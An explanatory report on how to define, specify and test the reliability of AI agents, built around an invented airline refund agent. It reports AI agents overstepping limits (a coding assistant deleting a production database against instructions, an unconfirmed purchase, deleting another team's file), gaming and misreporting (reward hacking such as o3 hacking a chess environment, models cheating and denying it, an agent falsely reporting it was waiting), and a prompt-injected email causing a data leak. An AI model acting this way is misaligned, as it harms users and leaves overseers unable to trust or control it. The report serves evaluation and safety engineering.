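# Reliability requirements for agentic AI: goals, planning, adaptation and work with other agents

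## What reliability means for an AI system that acts

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps, using tools that the surrounding software gives it. Agents write code, manage databases, book travel and deal with customers. Reliability is an engineering term for a system's ability to perform as required, under given conditions, for a given time. Aviation, rail signalling and nuclear power have long-standing methods for assessing it.

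For a program that classifies images, reliability mostly means giving accurate answers consistently. An agent can also fail by pursuing the wrong goal, carrying out a bad plan, losing a safeguard as its behaviour changes, or disrupting the work of other agents. Researchers disagree on whether all of these are failures of reliability, which affects what an operator may conclude when someone calls an agent reliable.

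### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

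A more mechanical description makes it easier to see what can break. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent as a decision-maker in a closed loop. A language model reads the instruction and the current state of the task and proposes a next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, turns that proposal into a tool call, such as a database query or a payment. It then adds the result to what the model reads next and starts the loop again. Memory carries information from one step to later ones, and sometimes from one task to later tasks. Careful designs also set time and spending limits that stop the loop, and add a verifier that checks proposals before they are executed.

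Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle refunds. The example and any figures used with it are invented. The airline is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, calculates the amount, issues the payment and writes to the customer. One such attempt, from instruction to end, is a run, and the full sequence of steps in a run is its trajectory.

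Even a chatbot that only answers questions can cause harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In that case, the harm came through a person who read the answer and bought a ticket, whereas an agent with a payment tool sends the money itself. The paper also describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

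An agent's steps also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The failure came from how the steps connected, as no single step was a familiar model error. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and resetting the agent to an earlier state would have undone neither.

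Restoring an agent's own state is often not enough to recover from a fault. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages rest on the judgement of an AI model, Claude, which annotated the runs, although the researchers compared its choice of starting point with human labels for most of them. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

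Retries also become riskier. Conventional payment software attaches a key to each request so the receiving service can recognise and discard repeats. An agent's model writes the request again each time, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the new version may not match the old key. If the refund agent loses its connection after paying and tries again, the customer may get the money twice.

### The engineering definition

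*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of agentic AI, starts from the international standard ISO 8402, which defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform a required function" in a stated environment, under stated operating conditions and for a stated period. The 1994 edition of that vocabulary, ISO's *Quality management and quality assurance* (1994), is no longer in force, but later definitions differ little. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability in its entry *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", for a given interval and under given conditions. The interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, applies the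 same wording to AI systems.

For the refund agent, the required function might be to pay each customer what the airline owes and nothing more. The operating conditions would include the bookings system, the fare rules, the tools, and the kinds of message customers send. It would often be better to measure the interval in runs than in days. Engineers also use "reliability" for a probability, as Electropedia's *reliability* (2014) notes, and that probability depends heavily on the interval. If each run fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.001, a single run succeeds 99.9% of the time, but the chance that a thousand runs in a row all succeed is only about 37%.

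Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition transfers directly to agents, because it assumes a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. An agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed when it was designed, and work in an environment that keeps changing. The refund agent avoids some of these problems because its job is narrow, but a general assistant with a web browser faces all of them.

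*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures from their causes. A failure is an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the airline stops refunding one class of ticket, but the scaffold keeps supplying an old copy of the rules. The old copy is a fault, which stays dormant until a customer with such a ticket writes in. The agent then records the ticket as refundable, which is an error. When the agent pays the refund, the service fails. Checking the record against the current rules before payment would have caught the error. A failure in one component also acts as a fault for any component that relies on it, so it can lead to further errors and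 failures.

The fault in the example is deliberately outside the model. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) counts 67 faults in how agents take in and keep context and memory, 48 at the interface between the agent framework and the model provider, and 38 in the agent's lifecycle and state. The interface faults include truncated prompts and requests that the provider rejects. These are counts of catalogued faults, so they do not show how often each kind occurs, but many of these faults would remain even with a better model.

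Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than its written specification. A system can comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". This matters more for agents than for most earlier software, because an agent's specification is often a few sentences of ordinary language.

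### How the required function has widened

The definition does not specify the required function, which has differed with each generation of systems. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025), a companion chapter to Xing and Lin's, distinguishes four kinds of system.

| System | Required function | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment and classical software | Predictable operation over time | Wear, corrosion, software bugs, maintenance mistakes |
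| Conventional AI | Consistent and accurate predictions, classifications or optimisations | Changing data, wrong labels, unstable models |
| Generative AI | Trustworthy, safe outputs that suit the context | Invented facts, bias, unsafe content |
| Agentic AI | Reasoning, planning, adapting and safely pursuing goals among other agents | Wrong goals, flawed reasoning, unsafe adaptation, conflicts between agents |

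Each added function brings new reliability requirements, and the earlier ones still apply. The refund agent still needs a working database, an accurate reading of the fare class and a truthful letter to the customer. It must also aim to pay what the airline owes and plan to check that the customer is entitled to a refund before it pays. If it learns from past cases, it must not learn to skip the approval step. If it shares the bookings database with other agents, its changes must not spoil their work.

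Xing and Lin list reasoning, goal alignment, planning, safe adaptation and interaction as functions of a reliable agentic system. This list is a classification and is not based on experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of reliability it extends. That definition requires a stated function, but Xing and Lin observe that an agent's specification may be ambiguous, incomplete or emergent.

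### Capability, safety and alignment

Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it. An airline could have two refund agents that each handle 60% of requests correctly but differ in reliability. The first is always right on simple tickets, which make up 60% of requests, and always wrong on multi-leg ones. The second has a 60% chance of being right on any request. The airline can use the first agent for simple tickets and send multi-leg ones to its staff, but there is no group of requests it can safely give the second. Rabanser and colleagues concede that capability and reliability are no longer distinct for an agent that is always right, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

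Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to put numbers on the difference. They split a model's error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts scatter around that average. If a correct refund scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, both agents have an average error of 0.40. The first agent's error is all bias. For the second, bias² is 0.4², or 0.16, and variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so 60% of its error comes from inconsistency.

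Safety concerns harm, and a system can have either safety or reliability without the other. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while polluting the land around it. A refund agent that passed every request to a human would never make a wrong payment, but it would not do the job the airline bought it for.

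Alignment here means agreement between the goal the principal intends and the goal the agent's behaviour promotes. The airline may want customers to receive what it owes them, while the agent's behaviour promotes keeping cash in the company. Every customer entitled to cash would then get a voucher instead. If the agent did this on every run, however the customer worded the request and even when it had to retry after a tool failed, it would pass tests of consistency. An agent can also aim at the right outcome but make different mistakes each time.

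Hägele and colleagues would classify the voucher agent's error as pure bias. In experiments on 2025 models, they found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their measure can't be used to determine which goal a model pursues, because an agent that misreads one fare rule the same way every time also shows pure bias, even though nothing is wrong with its goals.

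### Whether goals belong to reliability

Xing and Lin include goal alignment in the required function. On their account, the voucher agent is unreliable however consistently it behaves. The account of failure in Avižienis and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since the agent does not do what the airline intends. The advantage of including goal alignment is that nobody could properly certify such an agent as reliable. However, alignment is difficult to test, because someone has to establish what the principal wants and then infer the agent's goal from its behaviour. Xing and Lin suggest injecting conflicting goals into tests, but leave the method to future research. Using the term this broadly also makes a verdict of "unreliable" uninformative, since it would cover both an agent that loses track of bookings and one that cheats customers, though they need quite different repairs.

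Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a property that researchers can measure from behaviour under ordinary variation and accidental faults, which allowed them to compare 15 models on two sets of tasks. They leave out value alignment and acknowledge that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent (one whose stated confidence matches its success rate) may still pursue goals its user does not share. On their measure of outcome consistency, an agent that fails a task every time scores as well as one that always succeeds. They therefore warn against treating good reliability scores as sufficient grounds for deployment.

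Even this narrower scope does not exclude goals entirely, because any score for success depends on an answer key, and whoever wrote the key decided what the agent ought to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in one of their two task sets, which covers airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous specifications.

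Leveson objects that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe whole, because components that each work perfectly can still interact in a way that causes an accident. In a passage quoted in *System safety* (2018), she describes safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". Suppose the refund agent releases a customer's seat as soon as a claim arrives, and a second agent resells released seats. If the airline then rejects the claim, the customer has neither seat nor refund, although each agent met its own requirement. Under Leveson's approach, no score for the agent alone can establish safety. The analysis has to look for such gaps across the whole system, including the people and organisations that control it.

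Leveson's column also traces almost all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. In the hundreds of cases she has seen over about 40 years, none came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. But those cases involved software that follows its code, whereas the Replit assistant deleted a database despite an instruction not to. A systems-safety engineer could answer that a sentence in a prompt is a weak control, and that the real flaw was a design that let the assistant delete a production database. Even so, an agent's operator has to ask whether the agent follows its requirements as well as whether the requirements are right.

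The wide and narrow scopes can coexist if the requirements cover goals but the results for goals are kept separate from the others. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. The same reasoning applies to goals, since consistency cannot make up for the voucher agent's aim. An airline that took this approach would test separately whether the agent pays customers what they are owed, and would block its release if it did poorly, whatever its other scores.

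## How to write a reliability requirement for an agent

Before the airline can test its refund agent, it has to write down what the agent must do and how often it may fail. "The agent shall be reliable" specifies neither, so two managers could disagree about whether the agent met the requirement and have no way to settle it. If 40,000 customers wrote in during a month and the agent made 40 wrong payments, one manager might call it reliable because the errors were a small share of the total, and another might call it unreliable because 40 customers got the wrong amount.

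Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The requirement supplies the first two, so testers know what evidence to collect. The table gives a full requirement for the refund agent, in the order the airline would write it. All its numbers are illustrative.

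| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | For each refund request, decide whether the published policy entitles the customer to money, pay the amount due up to 500 euros, and write to the customer with the decision and the reason. |
| Operating conditions | Requests come by chat or email in English or Spanish, and some are incomplete or dishonest. The agent uses the listed versions of the model, policy, bookings system and payment tool. Up to 1 tool call in 100 fails. No other agent changes the bookings. |
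| Period | 40,000 requests a month. Each request counts once, however many retries it takes. |
| Critical failure | Discloses personal data to someone with no right to it: under 1 request in 100,000. |
| Serious failure | Acts outside its authority, even if no harm follows: under 1 in 10,000. |
| Moderate failure | Makes a wrong payment, which includes paying twice or refusing money the airline owes: under 1 in 1,000. |
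| Minor failure | Leaves the reason out of the letter, or hands over a case it should have settled: under 1 in 50. |
| Authority | May read a customer's bookings after an identity check, and refund each ticket once, to the original means of payment. May not change fares, bank details or the policy. |
| When to stop or ask | Hands the case to staff if the refund exceeds 500 euros, the identity check fails, the policy does not settle the case, or the payment tool does not confirm whether it has paid. Stops after 30 tool calls. |

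### Choices behind the wording

A wrongful refusal counts as a wrong payment in the table, so an agent cannot meet the limit by rejecting every claim. Testers can determine the correct answer to most requests from the published policy.

Listing the operating conditions partly answers Rabanser and colleagues' objection that an agent's conditions have no fixed boundary. The airline makes no promise about how well the agent handles a request in Finnish, but it can require the agent to hand such a request to staff. Pan and colleagues say the list should cover the intended users, the inputs, the tools and any hostile behaviour the agent should withstand. They also warn that test results for one configuration may not hold after the prompt, model or a tool changes, which is why the table refers to listed versions.

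The period determines what the airline divides by when it calculates a failure rate. A report of 30 wrong payments means little without the number of requests. Pan and colleagues use data on 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, by the self-driving cars of four companies testing on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

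An agent can fail even when the outcome is correct. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real account holder, so nobody was harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could get past the agent the same way. Under the refund agent's requirement, this would be a serious failure, and testers would have to read the trajectory to find it.

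To limit an agent's authority, Pan and colleagues suggest describing its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access as if it were an untrusted software account. For example, the payment system itself should reject any refund above 500 euros. Testing can't prove that an agent will never attempt a larger refund, but an engineer can inspect the rule that blocks it.

In Nowaczyk's example, an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of autonomous vehicles may read sensor data and run simulations. It may also reduce a vehicle's power, but only up to a set limit and with a command that staff can reverse. If data are missing or a check fails, the agent takes no action on the vehicle, explains why and calls a human.

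Pan and colleagues count stopping or asking for help as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks the grounds to continue. The requirement therefore has to distinguish a justified handover from a needless one, which is a minor failure in the table.

### Separate limits for severe failures

To judge whether each rate is acceptable, the airline should convert it into a number of events. At 40,000 requests a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 40 wrong payments, which could cost the airline up to 20,000 euros. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means 0.4 disclosures a month, or almost five a year. If five a year is too many, the airline should lower the limit before testing starts, although a lower limit takes more runs to verify. A single disclosure would push that month's observed rate above 1 in 100,000, so the limit has to refer to the underlying probability of a disclosure. The airline needs a separate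 rule for how to respond to each disclosure.

A combined score would hide these differences. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm it does when that happens:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Rabanser and colleagues set severity at 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose one refund agent commits low-severity violations in 4% of runs, and another commits high-severity violations in 1%. Both score 0.99. Over 40,000 requests, the first would commit 1,600 low-severity violations, and the second might expose the data of 400 customers. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average, but the score is itself an average and has the same weakness. Setting a separate limit for each class of failure avoids this, because good results in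 one class can't offset failures in another.

In tests on simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, while high-severity violations were rare. An average over these results would mostly reflect payment errors and would barely change if the number of disclosures changed.

Older safety-critical industries also set stricter targets for worse outcomes. Aviation authorities classify hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. The process industry uses safety integrity levels from the standard IEC 61508, which require a lower failure probability and more rigorous development when a dangerous failure would have worse consequences. For the strictest level, SIL 4, Rabanser and colleagues give a failure probability below 1 in 100,000.

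That figure looks the same as the refund agent's limit on disclosures, but the units differ. At about 55 requests an hour, the agent's limit is roughly one disclosure in 1,800 hours of service, which is about 550,000 times looser than the aviation target. The gap may be justified, since a leaked booking is far less serious than a crash, but an airline should not describe the agent's limit as aviation-grade.

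### Tighter targets as human review is removed

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. When a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is usually only a nuisance. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

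A simple calculation shows how much tighter the target has to become. If the agent proposes a wrong payment with probability *p*, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the probability that a wrong payment goes out is

*p* × (1 − *c*)

To keep errors that reach customers below 1 in 1,000 requests, an agent whose reviewers catch 90% of errors must be wrong in fewer than 1 request in 100. If reviewers catch only half, the limit is 1 in 500. With no review it is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the error rate allowed with the 90% reviewers.

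The airline has to measure *c*, because staff who approve hundreds of correct refunds a day may stop looking closely. Review also prevents harm only from the actions it covers. If staff approve payments but the agent chats with customers directly, a disclosure reaches the customer before anyone can stop it, so the limit on disclosures by the agent itself should be as strict as it would be without payment review.

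### Whether the environment matters more than autonomy

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, consider four characteristics of agents: autonomy, complex goals, complex environments and adaptability. They think the environment and adaptability together have the greatest effect on reliability in operation, because tests before release cover only some of the conditions an agent will meet and current agents adapt too poorly to cope with the rest. They suggest that autonomy may have no direct effect on reliability, but accept that it increases the risk of an agent choosing methods that conflict with human values.

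Their argument, which comes from a literature review, depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that the agent achieved a perfect reliability score before release, which they concede is impossible in practice for complex agents. They also assume dependable infrastructure and effective protection from attacks. Under these assumptions, an agent can fail after release only if it meets something new, so the environment is bound to look like the main cause of failure. They measure reliability as the share of tasks completed correctly, which does not reflect whether a person could have stopped an error before it did harm.

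The experiments by Rabanser and colleagues show that agents are also unreliable when nothing around them changes. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. When the researchers changed date formats, renamed fields or made tools fail, most models did almost as well as before. Rewording the instruction hurt some models more than others. But the changes to the environment were mild, so the results reveal little about how an agent would handle new fare rules or customers who had learned to manipulate it.

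A larger change can have a much larger effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first trial lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The new setting evidently mattered, as did the agent's authority to give away stock without asking anyone.

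Flehmig and colleagues make a good case for putting effort into the operating conditions, but not for giving an autonomous agent a looser reliability target. A changing environment can make an agent err more often, and with more autonomy, more of those errors reach customers.

### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans, among other means, to achieve this. The article gives no failure rates, so providers have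 to decide what level is appropriate.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents may never be subject to them. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A narrow refund agent would probably fall outside both groups. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are stricter on general-purpose systems, treating them as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

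Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 15 is poorly suited to agents. Accuracy requires a correct answer, but there isn't one when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Consistency usually means stable accuracy or robustness scores, so it has the same faults as those scores. These objections are weaker for the refund agent, whose policy settles most cases, than for an agent with broad discretion.

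They consider robustness the most suitable of the three because it concerns stable behaviour as conditions change. But the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. It largely leaves out changes in an agent's objectives and the pursuit of a goal by unintended means.

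Article 9 fills part of the gap by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. But it covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which may leave out unforeseen harms that emerge during use. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have no duties related to performance beyond logging and monitoring. Gardhouse and colleagues find this worrying because deployers often choose an agent's tools and permissions. An airline that bought a high-risk agent could therefore comply with the Act without writing down limits like those in the table.

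Official guidance in 2026 has dealt more with how to test and govern agents than with how often they may fail. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promotes voluntary guidelines, open protocols, and research into agent security and identity, but sets no reliability targets. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers agents as well as language models. In August, NIST followed it with a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own objectives. An airline would need a requirement like the refund agent's before it could use that method.

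Singapore launched its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) in January and updated it in May. The framework's first step is to assess and limit the risks of a deployment. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (the tendency to trust a system too readily). Flehmig and colleagues cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses highly autonomous systems without naming agentic AI. On their reading, such systems probably belong to a class whose risks current methods cannot adequately reduce.

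*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a kind of failure specific to agents. In a control incident, agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This resembles the refund agent's class of serious failures, but it excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a customer hid an instruction in an email and the agent obeyed it by revealing another passenger's booking, that would not be a control incident, but it would still be a critical failure under the airline's requirement, because the requirement's operating conditions include dishonest customers.

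## Stating the goal and testing whether the agent pursues it

The refund agent's requirement fills a table, but agents often work from much shorter instructions. Suppose a manager worried about a backlog adds "close tickets quickly" to the agent's prompt. The manager's intended goal is for customers to receive what the airline owes them sooner. The stated goal in the instruction is only to close tickets quickly. The pursued goal is whatever the agent's behaviour promotes, and it may match neither. The manager can fix a difference between the intended and stated goals by writing a better instruction, but that may not help if the agent pursues something other than the stated goal.

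### From the intended goal to the stated goal

The manager's line omits constraints the manager takes for granted, such as the identity check. It is also ambiguous, because a ticket might count as closed when the agent has replied or only when the money has arrived. And it conflicts with the rule that refunds above 500 euros go to staff, since those tickets stay open longer. The prompt does not specify which instruction takes priority.

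*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine the actions the user wants. Whether a request is adequate therefore depends on the context the agent has. If the refund agent can read a policy that defines a closed ticket as one with a completed payment, that ambiguity disappears.

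*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how different gaps in a task's instructions affect an agent's work. Each of its 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting directory permissions, had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored every run against the complete version, including requirements the agent had never seen.

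When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mainly increased the number of tokens (small units of text) that agents processed, by about 66,600 per run. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

A missing constraint is therefore the hardest gap for the airline to notice. An agent that hasn't been told what to produce often leaves the work unfinished, but one that hasn't been told about the identity check closes the ticket as usual. These violations are not evidence of disobedience, because nobody had given the agents the restriction.

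### From the stated goal to the pursued goal

Even a complete instruction can fail if it is ambiguous. Xing and Lin warn that AI systems may read ambiguous prompts literally and take actions that are technically correct but not what the person meant. For example, the refund agent could send each customer a two-line reply and close the ticket, so the customer has to open another.

The agent could also cheat, which means getting a good score or a "done" mark in a way that is forbidden or unintended. Researchers often call this reward hacking. If the manager's dashboard counts a ticket as closed whenever its status field changes, the agent could change the field without deciding the claim. Or it could break a constraint to reach the target, for example by skipping the identity check to save two minutes. An agent may also start with the right goal and drift from it during a long run.

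The airline can often find the cause by rerunning the case with one thing changed. If the agent skipped the identity check, testers first add the check to the instruction. If the agent then performs it, the original instruction was the problem. If it still skips the check, testers remove the line about closing tickets quickly. An agent that then performs the check can follow the rule but drops it to meet the speed target. One that still skips it may have a simpler problem, such as misreading the instruction or lacking access to the right tool.

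### When to ask and when to proceed

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it or act on its best guess. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts someone, delays the work, and erodes trust if the agent asks too often. They say an ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave a full decision rule to later work.

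A simple rule needs three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a customer with two bookings writes "please refund my flight". Correcting a refund of the wrong booking costs the airline 60 euros, and asking the customer which one they mean costs 3 euros in delay and annoyance (all figures are illustrative). The agent should ask if its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the airline cancelled one of the two flights that morning, that chance might be only 1%. The expected loss is 0.60 euros, so the agent should proceed. But if the refund also releases a seat on a full flight, a mistake might cost 600 euros. A 1% chance of error then means an expected loss of 6 euros, so the agent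 should ask.

Some answers barely reduce the agent's uncertainty. If an answer would reduce the chance of error from *p* to *r*, the agent should compare (*p* − *r*) × *L* with the burden of asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

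The value of a question also depends on how many cases the answer covers. The meaning of "closed" affects all 40,000 requests a month, so the agent or its developers should ask the manager once, before release, even if the answer takes a day. But the rule should not apply to limits on authority. An agent that weighed the identity check against a delay costing 3 euros could decide to skip the check whenever a customer seemed honest.

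An agent that doesn't notice the ambiguity can't use this calculation and will act as if *p* were zero. Pu and colleagues tested how well agents notice missing information and ask for it by removing one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could already do. In some runs, the agent had a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On one set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original task. With two pieces of information missing, that share fell to 38.7%, and the question tool raised it to 80.6%. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. The initial drop is large partly because the researchers deliberately included many versions on which agents had always failed. The recovery is more informative, although these models are now about a year old.

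Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause more trouble than leaving the detail out, because agents made confident but wrong assumptions. Huang and colleagues found instead that missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did, but the agents in their study received no answers to the questions they asked. When the researchers used each agent's results on the complete task to estimate the effect of full answers, missing goals did less damage than ambiguous ones.

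By the same estimate, most constraint violations would have remained even with answers. An agent that can finish the task without knowing a constraint may not ask about it. The airline should therefore put its constraints in the instruction rather than rely on the agent to ask about them. Huang and colleagues also found that how often agents asked varied more between scaffolds than between models, so developers may be able to change this without replacing the model.

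Telling an agent to ask when unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They then trained models by rewarding questions whose answers made the correct final answer more likely. A test of whether an agent asks at the right times should include fully specified tasks as well as incomplete ones, or an agent that always asks will get a perfect score. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts responses to incomplete queries into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing a gap. The difference between the last two matters to the airline because staff can correct a stated assumption.

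### Four ways to test the pursued goal

Testers can check something the agent cannot see. For the refund agent, they might compare the dashboard of closed tickets with the payment records. If the agent closes 98% of tickets but pays the right amount in only 90% of cases, the dashboard overstates its success. The difference could come from honest errors, so testers still have to find out how the agent closed the tickets it didn't pay correctly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes this easier by planting shortcuts in coding tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them, so testers don't have to rely on human or AI judges, who can miss cheating.

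Another approach is to set an impossible task, so that any apparent success is evidence of cheating. The research group Palisade told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of runs, and the earlier o1-preview attempted to in 36%. Both models are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. The airline could ask its agent to settle claims for bookings that no longer exist in the database. The right response would be to report the problem. Such a test can show that an agent is willing to cheat, but not how often it would cheat when it could complete the task honestly.

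In a third design, a rule blocks the only route to the target. For example, *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) banned air travel and then asked for an urgent arrival that required a flight. The correct response was a justified refusal. Under high pressure, the share of constraints that GPT-4o, an older model, satisfied fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success score rose from 0.609 to 0.690. The success score gave credit for either reaching the goal or justifiably refusing, so an agent could raise it by breaking the rule. Testers therefore need to report compliance separately. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help, and an AI judge found slightly more rationalising in its reasoning.

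Testers can also read whole trajectories, but reading thousands of them takes people too long. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each reported case. The tool can miss cases, so CAISI treats its figures as counts of detected cheating, not true rates. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, has released labelled transcripts that others can use to check such tools, including 103 in which a model bypassed or ignored task constraints without being prompted to.

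Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its trajectory. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

### How often agents cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared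 store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

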